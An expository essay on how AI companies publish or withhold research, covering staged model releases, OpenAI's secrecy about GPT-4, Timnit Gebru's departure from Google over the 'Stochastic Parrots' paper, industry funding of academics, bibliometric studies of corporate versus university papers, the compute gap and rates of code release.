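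For a while, other laboratories followed OpenAI's example. The Grover team held back its larger models at first, and the Israeli start-up AI21 Labs released only a small version of its text generator. But a staged release works only if nobody leaks the next stage. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that in 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator Stable Diffusion online before releasing the weights, which somebody leaked after 12 days.

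### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

OpenAI soon stopped releasing the weights of its main language models, which ended its use of staged release for them. In March 2019, a month after announcing GPT-2, it had set up a for-profit company to raise money, and Microsoft invested a billion dollars that summer. Its next model, GPT-3, had 175 billion weights. OpenAI published a long paper on it in 2020 that gave the network's design and the sources of its training text, but kept the weights and sold access to the model over the internet.

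OpenAI withheld most of the science behind GPT-4 as well. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the model's results on dozens of exams, including a score around the top 10 percent on a simulated bar exam. It also explains how OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's performance from much smaller models. But it describes the model only as a Transformer that OpenAI trained on public and licensed data and then fine-tuned with human feedback. It does not give the model's size, the hardware or the computing power used to train it, or explain how OpenAI assembled the data. The graph of the successful prediction shows computing power only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so a reader cannot work out how much GPT-4 used. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" and said it planned to show further details to outside experts who could advise it on what to publish.

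Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of AlexNet's three creators, told The Verge that both reasons were "self evident" (downes.ca). He said of the company's earlier openness, "Flat out, we were wrong" (Fortune, 2023). He argued that it made no sense to give away a technology that would eventually become extremely powerful.

A month later he gave a more detailed view in Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023). He said that open models keep power from concentrating in the companies that build AI, but that releasing very powerful future models would be irresponsible. He also said that current models were not yet that capable. If so, competition was probably the main reason for the secrecy about GPT-4. Safety is a good argument for keeping a dangerous model's weights private, but a weaker one for hiding its training text, which outsiders need to know to look for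 biases or check whether the model had already seen the exam questions.

Other companies also became more secretive after ChatGPT. Albergotti (2024), in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*, reported that leading firms were telling staff to keep their advances secret, and in some cases to stop publishing papers. When he asked the head of one large AI company whether it would publish its discoveries, the man looked at him as if he were crazy. Google had said little about how its Gemini models worked. Anthropic, which Clark and several other former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021, said it published all of its safety research but held back findings that would help competitors build better models. OpenAI had predicted a similar change in its 2018 charter, but it gave safety and security as the reasons for publishing less and did not mention competition.

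Some firms found a compromise. Nicolas Chapados, who led research at the software company ServiceNow, told Hemmadi that when his group published work related to ServiceNow's products, it replaced the company's private data with public data. Readers can repeat the experiment, but they don't learn how well the method works on the company's own data.

Competition later pushed OpenAI partly back towards openness. In early 2025, after the success of China's DeepSeek, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been on the "wrong side of history" about open models, but that not everyone there agreed (Tangermann, in *Sam Altman Regrets Ditching Open Source*). That August OpenAI released two models called gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, but did not publish their training text.

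### The paper Google wanted withdrawn

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team. She was known for a 2018 study which found that commercial face-analysis programs made far more mistakes on dark-skinned women than on white men. In 2020 she and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, wrote a paper with several colleagues about the risks of large language models. Google already used one of these models, BERT, in its search engine.

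Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, did no new experiments. They reviewed earlier work and made four main arguments:

1. Training large models uses a lot of energy. The benefits go mostly to people who are already well off, while climate change hurts poor communities first.
2. Text from the web overrepresents some groups, such as young people in rich countries, and contains a good deal of racism and sexism. Companies collect so much of it that nobody can check what is there, so they should collect only as much as they can document.
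3. Research on ever larger models takes effort away from other approaches, including ones that might lead to programs that really understand language.
4. The models produce fluent text without understanding it, and readers naturally assume that somebody meant what it says. This makes the models useful for deception and their mistakes easy to miss.

Many of these concerns had been raised before. Bender and colleagues took their most striking figure from Emma Strubell's 2019 study, which estimated that one search for a better Transformer, run by Google, had released 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about as much as 57 people cause in a year. In April 2021 Google researchers, including Jeff Dean, reported that the search had released only about 3 tonnes. Strubell's group had misunderstood how Google ran it, an easy mistake because Google had not published the search's energy use.

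### Two accounts of Gebru's departure

Google reviewed every paper that its employees wanted to publish outside the company, usually to catch trade secrets and other sensitive material. Gebru submitted the paper for review on 7 October 2020, and Google approved it the next day (Vice). She and her co-authors then sent it to a conference. In November her managers told her to withdraw it.

Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces what Gebru and Dean, who led Google's AI research, wrote to colleagues. Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy teams about the paper before she started writing, and had asked more than 30 researchers for comments. Two months later, she was called to a meeting at a few hours' notice and told to retract the paper within about a week. At first nobody would explain what was wrong with it. Her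 manager was later allowed to read the criticisms to her from a confidential document, but she could not find out who had written them. She sent a detailed reply and got no answer.

Dean wrote that Google required two weeks for such reviews, and that the authors had shared the paper only a day before the conference deadline. A group from several departments then examined it and found that it ignored too much relevant research, such as recent work on making large models more efficient and less biased. According to Dean, Gebru replied that she would leave unless Google met certain conditions, including telling her who had been consulted. Google accepted this as a resignation.

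Gebru said that Google had fired her. She had asked to agree on a final date when she returned from holiday, but Google cut off her email before then (MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020)). The two accounts overlap, since she had offered to leave later if Google refused her conditions, and Google refused them and ended her employment at once. Within two days, more than 1,400 Google employees and 1,900 other people had signed a letter of protest.

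Dean's complaint about the paper's treatment of energy had some substance, as the later figures show, but Gebru could not have cited those figures because Google had not yet published them. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said that the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of their references. The draft already cited 128 works, and Bender said she was open to adding more. Missing references are normally a reason to revise a paper, and the conference had its own reviewers to ask for that. Google instead demanded a withdrawal, which suggests that it objected to the paper's message as well as its scholarship, though only the people who made the decision can know.

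The conference accepted the paper, which appeared in March 2021 with four names on it. One was "Shmargaret Shmitchell", a pseudonym for Margaret Mitchell, who had led the ethical AI team with Gebru. Google had fired Mitchell in February, saying she had copied confidential files. In her slides for a later talk, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, Bender (2021) also credits Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson, three Google researchers whose names are missing from the published version. The dispute made the paper famous.

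### Google's review of sensitive topics

Three weeks after Gebru left, Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020) revealed that Google had added another stage of review in June 2020. Researchers had to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before working on a "sensitive topic". These topics included face analysis and any attempt to sort people by race, gender or politics. Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020) lists others, including the oil industry, China, Israel, religion, self-driving cars, and bias in Google's own services.

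Reuters found at least three cases in which Google had asked authors not to present its technology in a negative light. In one, a senior manager reviewed a paper on content recommendation systems, such as YouTube's, and told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", though the manager added that they need not hide from the real challenges. A draft had raised concerns that such systems could spread disinformation and increase political polarisation. The published version instead referred to promoting accurate information and a diversity of content.

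Google declined to comment on the Reuters report. The two reporters, Dave and Dastin, quoted an internal Google page which said that even projects that seemed harmless increasingly raised ethical, legal or reputational problems. Regulators in many countries were investigating Google, so this concern was reasonable, and a lawyer's advice can also protect the people a study describes. But unlike a rule against revealing secrets, which limits what a paper can disclose, an instruction about tone changes what readers will conclude from the paper.

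In February 2021 Google finished an internal investigation of Gebru's departure but did not publish the findings. It put Marian Croak, an experienced engineer, in charge of a new organisation for responsible AI, and Dean promised to clarify how papers are approved (NDTV).

### What readers can infer from company papers

Selective publication can mislead readers even if every paper is accurate. Suppose a company runs 20 studies of whether its products cause a certain harm, and 10 find that they do. If it publishes 3 of those 10 and 9 of the others, a quarter of the 12 published papers will report harm, although half of the 20 studies found it.

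Selective publication matters much less for a paper like the one on ResNet. Anyone could train a ResNet and see whether it worked, regardless of how many failed designs Microsoft had left out. But outsiders can't repeat a study of how YouTube's recommendations affect viewers, because they don't have the data. They have to trust the company's account without seeing any studies it held back. Former DeepMind employees claimed in 2025 that the lab had withheld results unflattering to Gemini, which raises the same problem.

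Companies may also influence academics by paying them. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, compares large technology companies with the tobacco industry. From the 1950s, American tobacco companies funded a great deal of university research. This made them look responsible, gave them some say over which questions scientists studied, and helped them find experts who would speak in their favour. The Abdallas argue that technology companies' grants to universities can do the same.

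The comparison with tobacco companies is useful but has limits. Tobacco companies paid for research to cast doubt on evidence that their product killed people. Most technology company grants support technical work, and a translation program's score does not depend on who paid for it. The Abdallas also show that companies have the means to influence academics, but not that they have changed any results. Company funding is so common, as Abdalla's later study found, that little can be inferred about an individual researcher who receives it, and many critics of the industry have received some too. The argument is most convincing for research on regulation and on the harms of the companies' own products, where the sponsor clearly prefers one answer.

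Evidence from medicine suggests that academics should not rely on their own sense of independence. Hagendorff and Meding (2020), in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, cite studies in which small gifts from companies influenced doctors who believed they were unaffected. They also searched 10,772 papers from three leading machine learning conferences between 2015 and 2019. Between 15 and 20 percent of the purely academic papers named a company in their acknowledgements, but only three of all the papers contained an explicit statement about conflicts of interest. The conferences had not generally asked for one, though in 2020 NeurIPS began to require authors to disclose their funding. Disclosure is a modest remedy, since Hagendorff and Meding also cite experiments in which people who had admitted a conflict felt freer to exaggerate.

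They also found that company papers considered social impact no less than academic papers did, which is evidence against the idea that companies ignored the subject. However, they measured this by searching for relevant terms, so a paper praising a product's fairness counts the same as one criticising it. Their data also ends before Google introduced its review of sensitive topics.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies and six American universities, and identified 1,178 that dealt with safety or reliability. The companies increasingly concentrated on training models to behave well and testing them before release. They paid less and less attention to bias, which by then was mostly studied by academics. Only 4 percent of company papers dealt with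 high-stakes problems of models in use, such as misinformation, medical advice or persuasion.

Strauss and colleagues conclude that commercial incentives lead companies to neglect these problems. This is plausible, but the universities' share was only 6 percent, and the small gap suggests that fear of embarrassing an employer is not the main reason for the neglect. The study also left out the long safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic publish with their models, which cover some of the same risks. Strauss and colleagues also point to limited access to data as a reason for the neglect. Only the companies have records of users' conversations with their chatbots, so a professor who wants to study harm to users usually has to ask a company for the data.

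## How much of the field's growth came from companies

About 3,800 people attended NIPS in 2015, three times as many as in 2010, and about 13,000 attended in 2019. Researchers submitted 6,743 papers in 2019 and 21,575 in 2025. The organisers accepted 21 percent in 2019 and 25 percent in 2025, so the number of published papers grew mainly because researchers submitted more.

*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) counted the papers at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and the broader AI conferences AAAI and IJCAI.

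| Year | Papers at all five | Papers at NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,924 | 403 |
| 2017 | 2,667 | 679 |
| 2019 | 4,695 | 1,428 |
| 2021 | 6,616 | 2,334 |
| 2024 | 12,026 | 4,035 |

The total number of papers grew about sixfold from 2015. Coakley and colleagues describe the growth as tenfold because they start from 1,206 papers in 2014, a year when IJCAI did not meet. The total grew by roughly 25 percent a year until 2019 and 21 percent a year afterwards.

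### Who wrote the extra papers

The best figures for estimating companies' share of this growth come from computer vision. At the five conferences that Kotseruba and colleagues studied, the number of papers rose from about 1,000 in 2010 to nearly 2,500 in 2019. Joint papers by university and company authors rose from 15 to 37 percent of the total, while company-only papers stayed between 2 and 6 percent. The table below uses a rounded 2019 total of 2,500 and an assumed company-only share of 4 percent in both years.

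| Authors | 2010 | 2019 | Increase | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities only | 810 | 1,475 | 665 | 44% |
| Universities and companies | 150 | 925 | 775 | 52% |
| Companies only | 40 | 100 | 60 | 4% |
| Total | 1,000 | 2,500 | 1,500 | 100% |

Of the 1,500 extra papers, 835 (56 percent) had at least one company author. Companies working alone produced only 4 percent. If universities and companies each get half the credit for a joint paper, companies account for 30 percent of the growth.

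These figures don't measure how many papers would not exist without companies. A professor who takes a part-time job at Facebook may list both employers on every paper, including those they would have written with their students anyway. The share of vision researchers who listed both an academic and a corporate employer rose from under 1 percent to 9 percent over the decade.

Larger teams also raised the number of papers with a company author. University teams grew from an average of 3 authors to 4.5 over the decade. In 2010, 7 percent of vision authors worked only for companies. If these authors had joined teams at random, about 20 percent of papers with three authors would have included one, and about 30 percent of papers with five. The share of authors who worked only for companies rose to 17 percent, but some of the rise in joint papers would have happened even if it had stayed at 7 percent.

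However, counting authors misses the work academics built on company research without a company co-author. A doctoral student who fine-tuned BERT, for example, appears in the table's first row. Albergotti describes a "virtuous cycle" in which companies hired academics, let them publish, and so passed their advances back to universities.

### Why the estimates differ

Kotseruba and colleagues cite informal counts that found company participation in 20 to 25 percent of ICML papers in 2017 and 45 percent in 2018. Another count put the company share of ICML and NeurIPS papers at 22 percent in 2019. The true share is very unlikely to have doubled and then halved within two years, so the people counting probably used different rules.

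One way to measure companies' involvement is to count funding instead of employers. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) uses a database of the funders that authors name in their acknowledgements. At ten leading conferences, not including NeurIPS, the share of papers with company funding rose from under 2 percent in 2015 to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022. These figures are much lower than those for computer vision, mainly because a Google employee has no Google grant to acknowledge, but also because some academics forget to name their funders. However, the study counts a professor with a Google grant and no job there as industry-funded, while a count of employers would treat the same professor as purely academic.

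The count also depends on which organizations are treated as companies. Hagendorff and Meding searched for 34 names, a list that left out Baidu and the Chinese vision company SenseTime but included the Vector Institute, a non-profit in Toronto. Their count will therefore miss some company papers and wrongly include a few others, but it still shows the same trend as the vision figures. Between 2015 and 2019, the share of joint papers at NeurIPS, ICML and CVPR rose by 3.6 percentage points a year, while the share from companies alone hardly changed.

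The choice of conference also affects the results. Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, found that only 9 percent of 20,549 papers at AAAI and IJCAI between 2010 and 2023 were joint work between industry and academia, compared with 23 percent of the vision papers from 2010 to 2019. Microsoft's Beijing laboratory took part in 612 of the AAAI and IJCAI papers and Google in only 57, so data from these two conferences alone would make Google look like a minor research company.

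The studies that extend beyond 2019 all find that the companies' share has passed its peak. Coakley and colleagues found that industry-affiliated papers peaked between 2018 and 2021. Joint papers at AAAI and IJCAI peaked in 2020 and 2021, and company funding peaked in 2020. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that companies increasingly skip conferences and post their reports on arXiv, where AI preprints have multiplied, or on their own websites, as Meta and OpenAI did with Llama and GPT-4.

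The number of conference papers from companies can rise even as their share falls, so Coakley and colleagues are wrong to infer from the falling share that companies now publish fewer. If the share had fallen from 30 percent in 2021 to 20 percent in 2024, the number of company papers would still have risen from about 1,985 to 2,405, because the total nearly doubled. The falling share does imply that universities wrote more than their previous share of the papers added since the peak.

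### Citations and new topics

A count of papers gives ResNet the same weight as a little-read paper, so several groups have also looked at citations. CSET compared leading American companies and universities and found that nearly all the well-known company labs published far fewer machine learning papers than universities, but that researchers cited company papers more. The companies' leading papers were more often written with universities than by a company alone. Since 2010, papers with only university authors have made up a stable majority of each year's 100 most-cited.

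Kotseruba and colleagues got a similar result for vision using PageRank, which gives more weight to citations from influential papers. Universities alone produced 67 of the decade's top 100 papers. However, older papers have had longer to gather citations, and most of them came from universities. When the researchers ranked each year's papers separately, company-affiliated papers gained on academic ones from 2015, briefly overtook them in 2018 and were about level with them in 2019.

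Gnewuch and Ruas found that papers from 2018 to 2022 with company funding had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with only public or non-profit funding and 10 for papers that named no funder.

They also report that 12 percent of industry-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4 percent of papers with other funding. This comparison is misleading because it relies on the h-index, the largest number h such that h papers have at least h citations each. The 4,801 industry-funded papers had an h-index of 570, which is 12 percent of their total. The 25,190 papers with other funding had an h-index of 893, which is 4 percent of theirs. An industry-funded paper therefore needed 570 citations to count as high-impact, while the others needed 893. A larger group will nearly always look worse by this measure.

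Funding and citations were weakly correlated overall, at 0.133. Gnewuch and Ruas say this means funding accounts for 13.3 percent of the variation in citations, but the usual measure is the square of the correlation, which is less than 2 percent.

Some of the companies' citation advantage probably comes from hiring people who were already widely cited. Some comes from papers about tools, since researchers often cite the PyTorch paper just because they used PyTorch. In computer vision, Kotseruba and colleagues ruled out the explanation that company papers were cited more because they more often came with code.

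Hagendorff and Meding asked whether companies also took up new ideas sooner. They searched papers for "reinforcement", as in reinforcement learning, and "adversarial", which appears in work on fooling neural networks and in generative adversarial networks, a popular method of generating images. The share of papers containing these words was on average 11.5 percentage points higher among company papers than academic ones, and academics reached the same level about two years later. Searches for "deep" and "convolution" gave similar results.

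This is decent evidence that companies moved faster, but weaker evidence that they set the direction. Hagendorff and Meding searched for words they already knew had become popular, so they could not find subjects that companies had pursued without success. They also left the reference lists in the text, so a paper could count just for citing somebody else's work on a subject. The group of company-only papers was small enough for one lab to affect the average, and DeepMind published a great deal on reinforcement learning. The adversarial method of generating pictures came from the University of Montreal, where Ian Goodfellow and his colleagues invented it in 2014.

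Company research does have slightly different citation habits from other research, but the differences seem too small to justify another worry, that it has become a closed circle. Gnewuch and Ruas found that industry-funded papers gave about 2 percentage points more of their citations to other industry-funded papers than one would expect from the habits of other researchers. But papers with public funding, and papers with none, favoured their own kind even more. Industry-funded papers also cited slightly newer work, with references averaging 4.79 years old, compared with 5.03 years for unfunded papers. Their references were a little more concentrated too, with 77 percent going to the ten most-cited subjects, compared with 72 percent for unfunded papers.

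### Other causes of the growth

A research field can grow because the work gets easier, or because more people want to do it and somebody pays them. Company publications made the work easier, but so did ImageNet, which came from universities, and graphics processors, which Nvidia had opened up to general-purpose programming in 2007. Nvidia is also a company, but it helped by selling processors rather than by publishing research.

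About 100,000 people signed up for Stanford's free online course in machine learning in 2011. Investors put large sums into AI start-ups later in the decade, and companies' high salaries gave students a good reason to choose the subject. China's universities also expanded quickly. Eight of the ten academic institutions with the most joint papers in Yamauchi and Katsurai's study are Chinese.

Governments paid for more of the research than companies did. According to Gnewuch and Ruas, public and non-profit bodies funded 51 percent of the papers between 2018 and 2022, while companies funded 10 percent. The rest named no funder, and company employees or academics on their ordinary salaries probably wrote many of those. These figures don't show whether the field grew because governments spent more, and governments may have spent more because the field was growing.

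Timing is a problem for any explanation that relies mainly on company software. Attendance at NIPS had already tripled by December 2015, a month after Google released TensorFlow and more than a year before PyTorch. Google and Microsoft were hiring and publishing by then, and word2vec was available, but most of the releases that academics later depended on had not yet come out.

Theoretical papers offer another rough check. Proving a theorem about learning requires no framework, trained weights or graphics processor, so better tools should have done little to increase the number of such papers. Coakley and colleagues classed 15 percent of the papers at the five conferences as theoretical in 2015 and 6 percent in 2024. By that measure, theoretical papers rose from about 290 to 720, or about two and a half times, while papers with experiments rose from about 1,640 to 11,300, or nearly sevenfold.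 If the general rush into the field multiplied both kinds by about two and a half, other causes multiplied the experimental papers by a further factor of nearly three.

Tools are the obvious candidate for that further increase, but this check cannot separate the effect of company tools from that of graphics processors and university datasets. The check is also less reliable because the share of theory was unusually high in 2015, and because newcomers may have preferred experiments or thought that reviewers did.

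Properly separating the effect of corporate releases from other causes of growth would require comparing researchers who received a release with similar researchers who did not. Suppose the number of language papers rose from 500 to 1,500 after BERT's release, while the number in a field without such a release rose from 500 to 900. The difference of 600 would be a first estimate of BERT's effect. But Google's researchers worked on language partly because they expected progress there, so the number of language papers might have grown faster even without BERT.

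Delayed releases would make a better test, because they change what outsiders can use without changing how interesting the subject is. Facebook published Mask R-CNN ten months before its code, and DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 six months before its code. One could compare how quickly outsiders built on each method before and after the code appeared. For public funding, one could follow applicants who narrowly won or narrowly missed a grant, much as Miserocchi and colleagues compared accepted and rejected ICLR authors. Such studies would estimate the effect of a single release or grant programme. Adding up the effects for a whole field would still be difficult, because cheap processors and free software each make the other more useful.

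A simpler approach is to count the papers that needed a particular release. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) found 65 papers at NeurIPS 2021 that studied or experimented with BERT and its close relatives, about 3 percent of the conference's papers. By contrast, most of the 2022 language papers that Aitken and colleagues sampled used a pretrained model of some kind. A company release could therefore greatly change one branch of the field while barely affecting the number of papers in another.

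### The gap in computing power

Some researchers argue that companies also limited what universities could contribute. In 2020 Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed argued that deep learning needs so much computing power that it favours large companies and elite universities, an effect they called the "de-democratization" of AI. They published a follow-up with Neil Thompson in *Science* in 2023. According to figures that Aitken and colleagues quote from the follow-up, companies' share of the largest AI models rose from 11 percent in 2010 to 96 percent in 2021, and in 2021 Google spent more on DeepMind alone than the US government spent on all non-military AI.

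Besiroglu and colleagues found much the same in a collection of about 650 notable models. Among the quarter of models that used the most computing power for their time, universities made about 65 percent in the early 2010s and about 10 percent in the early 2020s. By 2022, companies working alone made 81 percent. Of the 23 models from that year with more than a billion weights, companies alone made 16 and universities alone made one.

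University departments cannot keep up with the growth in computing power used to train notable models, mostly because of the cost. That computing power has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, which over ten years makes 20 doublings, or roughly a millionfold increase. If the chips that a fixed budget can buy become twice as powerful every two years, they improve only 32-fold in the same time. The rest of the increase has to come from spending tens of thousands of times more money, which a university department cannot do. It would also need engineers to keep thousands of chips working together, and universities rarely have permanent staff for that job.

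The gap is smaller in everyday research but still considerable. In NeurIPS 2021 papers that described their equipment, teams with company authors reported hardware about five times as powerful as that of academic teams. About 30 percent of the company teams had better equipment than the best-equipped academics.

Academics also seem to have moved away from subjects that need a lot of computing. Besiroglu and colleagues searched about 1.2 million abstracts from 2012 to 2021 for words such as "GPU" and "large-scale". In a typical subject, a 10 percent rise in the use of such words was associated with a 1.7 percent fall in the share of papers written only by academics. In language modelling, the fall was 2.8 percent. This is only a correlation, and companies may have been entering those subjects for commercial reasons while academics carried on as before.

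The case is strong for the largest models, but much weaker for research as a whole. The figures above show that university-only papers in vision rose by about 80 percent over the 2010s, even as universities' share fell. Most researchers do not need to train a record-breaking model. Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge that academic research is more varied than companies' research and often needs little computing, and that gaining another point on a familiar benchmark may teach a scientist very little. David Wu's KataGo showed how much computing better methods can save. Free trained models such as BERT also let academics study systems they could not have built.

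The measurements may also be biased towards companies. Besiroglu and colleagues included a model only if it was highly cited, historically important or the best at some task, and the best model at a task is often the one that used the most computing power. They tried to limit the bias by leaving out models that qualified only because many people used them. A less selective sample would probably still contain more academic models, but hardly enough to reverse such a large change.

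If governments regard the gap as a problem, they can pay to narrow it. The United States and Britain have started programmes that give academics computing time. Besiroglu and colleagues note that many of the large models made outside companies came from Chinese organisations, including the government-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. This suggests the gap depends partly on how much a country is willing to spend. Besiroglu and colleagues recommend directing public computing time towards work that companies are likely to neglect, such as testing large models for safety and building models for neglected diseases.

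### Which papers come with code

Academics can build on a paper more easily if its code is public. Studies differ on whether companies release code less often than universities do.

| Papers | Code from university authors | Code from company authors |
|---|---|---|
| Five vision conferences, 2010–2019 (Kotseruba and colleagues) | 17% | 19% |
| AAAI and IJCAI, 2014 and 2016 (Coakley and colleagues) | 11% | 10% |
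| New models at NeurIPS (Besiroglu and colleagues) | 81% | 49% |
| EMNLP, 2022 (Aitken and colleagues) | 94% | 75% |

In three of the rows, one company author is enough to put a paper in the last column. In the NeurIPS row, the last column is an estimate for papers with only company authors. Besiroglu and colleagues had only 94 suitable papers, most of them from universities, and estimated how the chance of releasing code changes with the share of authors who work for companies. Going from none to all divides the odds of release by about 4.6. University teams had an 81 percent chance of releasing code, or odds of about 4.4 to 1. Dividing by 4.6 gives slightly less than 1 to 1, or a probability of 49 percent. With so few papers, the real gap could be a good deal smaller or larger.

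Coakley and colleagues (2026) found that company-affiliated papers have been better documented than academic ones since 2018, which appears to contradict the last two rows. They used one of Google's language models to process all 56,800 papers from 2014 to 2024 and check each experimental one for seven things, including code, public data, the hardware used and the settings of the experiment. They compared the two groups on each item for each conference and year. Company-affiliated papers did better in 200 comparisons and academic papers in 177, with one tie. This difference over the whole period could be due to chance, but academic papers were ahead in the early years and company-affiliated papers were ahead from 2018.

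Looking at code separately largely resolves the conflict. In the same data, academic papers were more likely than company-affiliated papers to offer code, at all five conferences and in every year from 2022 to 2024. Company-affiliated papers more often explained how the data had been divided for training and testing, and they usually relied more on public datasets. A company can describe an experiment carefully and run it on public data without releasing its code.

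The counting method also affects the result. Coakley and colleagues treated a paper as industry-affiliated if it had at least one company author, but Yamauchi and Katsurai found that academics lead most joint papers, so many of these papers follow the habits of a university group. Coakley and colleagues add that companies may now submit to conferences mainly the work they are happy to share. Each comparison counts the same whether the gap is one percentage point or thirty, so the tally of 200 wins to 177 doesn't show how large the differences are.

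Both groups have become much more open. The share of experimental papers that offer code rose from 13 percent in 2014 to 69 percent in 2024. Conference rules seem to explain little of this increase. Between 2019 and 2023, four of the five conferences introduced checklists asking authors what they had documented, and the fifth invited an optional statement. Coakley and colleagues compared the trend for each item at each conference before and after these changes, and only 15 of the 35 trends became steeper, which is no better than chance.

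They also estimate that the share of experimental papers whose results others could reproduce rose from 28 to 64 percent over the decade. An increase is plausible, but the estimate rests on an earlier attempt to reproduce just 22 papers. It succeeded for six of the seven papers that shared both code and data, and for five of the 15 that shared only data.

Conference papers are also only part of what companies do. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that AI companies are withholding key information. This is consistent with papers being better documented, because a company can publish a careful paper on a minor method while revealing very little about its main model.

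### Start-ups that never led a paper

Most of the company research in these counts came from a small number of rich firms. In July 2026 John Ioannidis of Stanford and his colleagues posted a study of 317 AI "unicorns", private companies valued at more than a billion dollars at some point between 1998 and 2025. Ioannidis had made a similar criticism in 2015, when he pointed out that the blood-testing start-up Theranos, later found to be a fraud, had published no peer-reviewed research.

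His group looked for articles, conference papers and preprints in which someone from the start-up had a leading role as an author. More than half of the companies had none, according to the Chinese news report *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* ("More than half of AI start-ups have never published a research paper") (许, 2026). The others had produced 2,077, a third of them preprints. The top 5 percent of companies, about 16 firms, received over 90 percent of the citations, and OpenAI alone received nearly 40 percent. Even at OpenAI, which has about 4,500 employees, only eight people had five or more such papers.

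Together, the unicorns accounted for about one in 1,000 AI papers published in 2025. In a report reposted by Roughly Daily, Ioannidis called the lack of scientific documentation "a very weird paradox" in a field that is supposedly reshaping science. He argued that without papers, outsiders cannot tell whether a company's claims are true.

Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, which hosts free models, objected that start-ups work faster than peer review and often announce their research in blog posts and technical reports instead. The study did not track these. He thinks where a company publishes matters less than whether it releases enough code, data or trained weights for others to check the work and build on it. Nur Ahmed, the economist who studied why AI firms publish, was not surprised by the result. He pointed out that a drug company can publish a discovery and still protect it with a patent,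 whereas an AI company usually gains little from disclosure.

Ghosh's objection is partly right. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 was useful to academics whether or not a paper came with it, and the rule about leading authors leaves out start-up employees who helped on a university's paper. But a blog post can be little more than an advertisement, and counting all of them would make the start-ups look more open than they are. Many of the 317 companies probably do little research and build products on other firms' models, so it is normal for them to have no papers. A lack of papers is more of a problem for companies that claim scientific breakthroughs, but a count of papers doesn't distinguish between the two groups.
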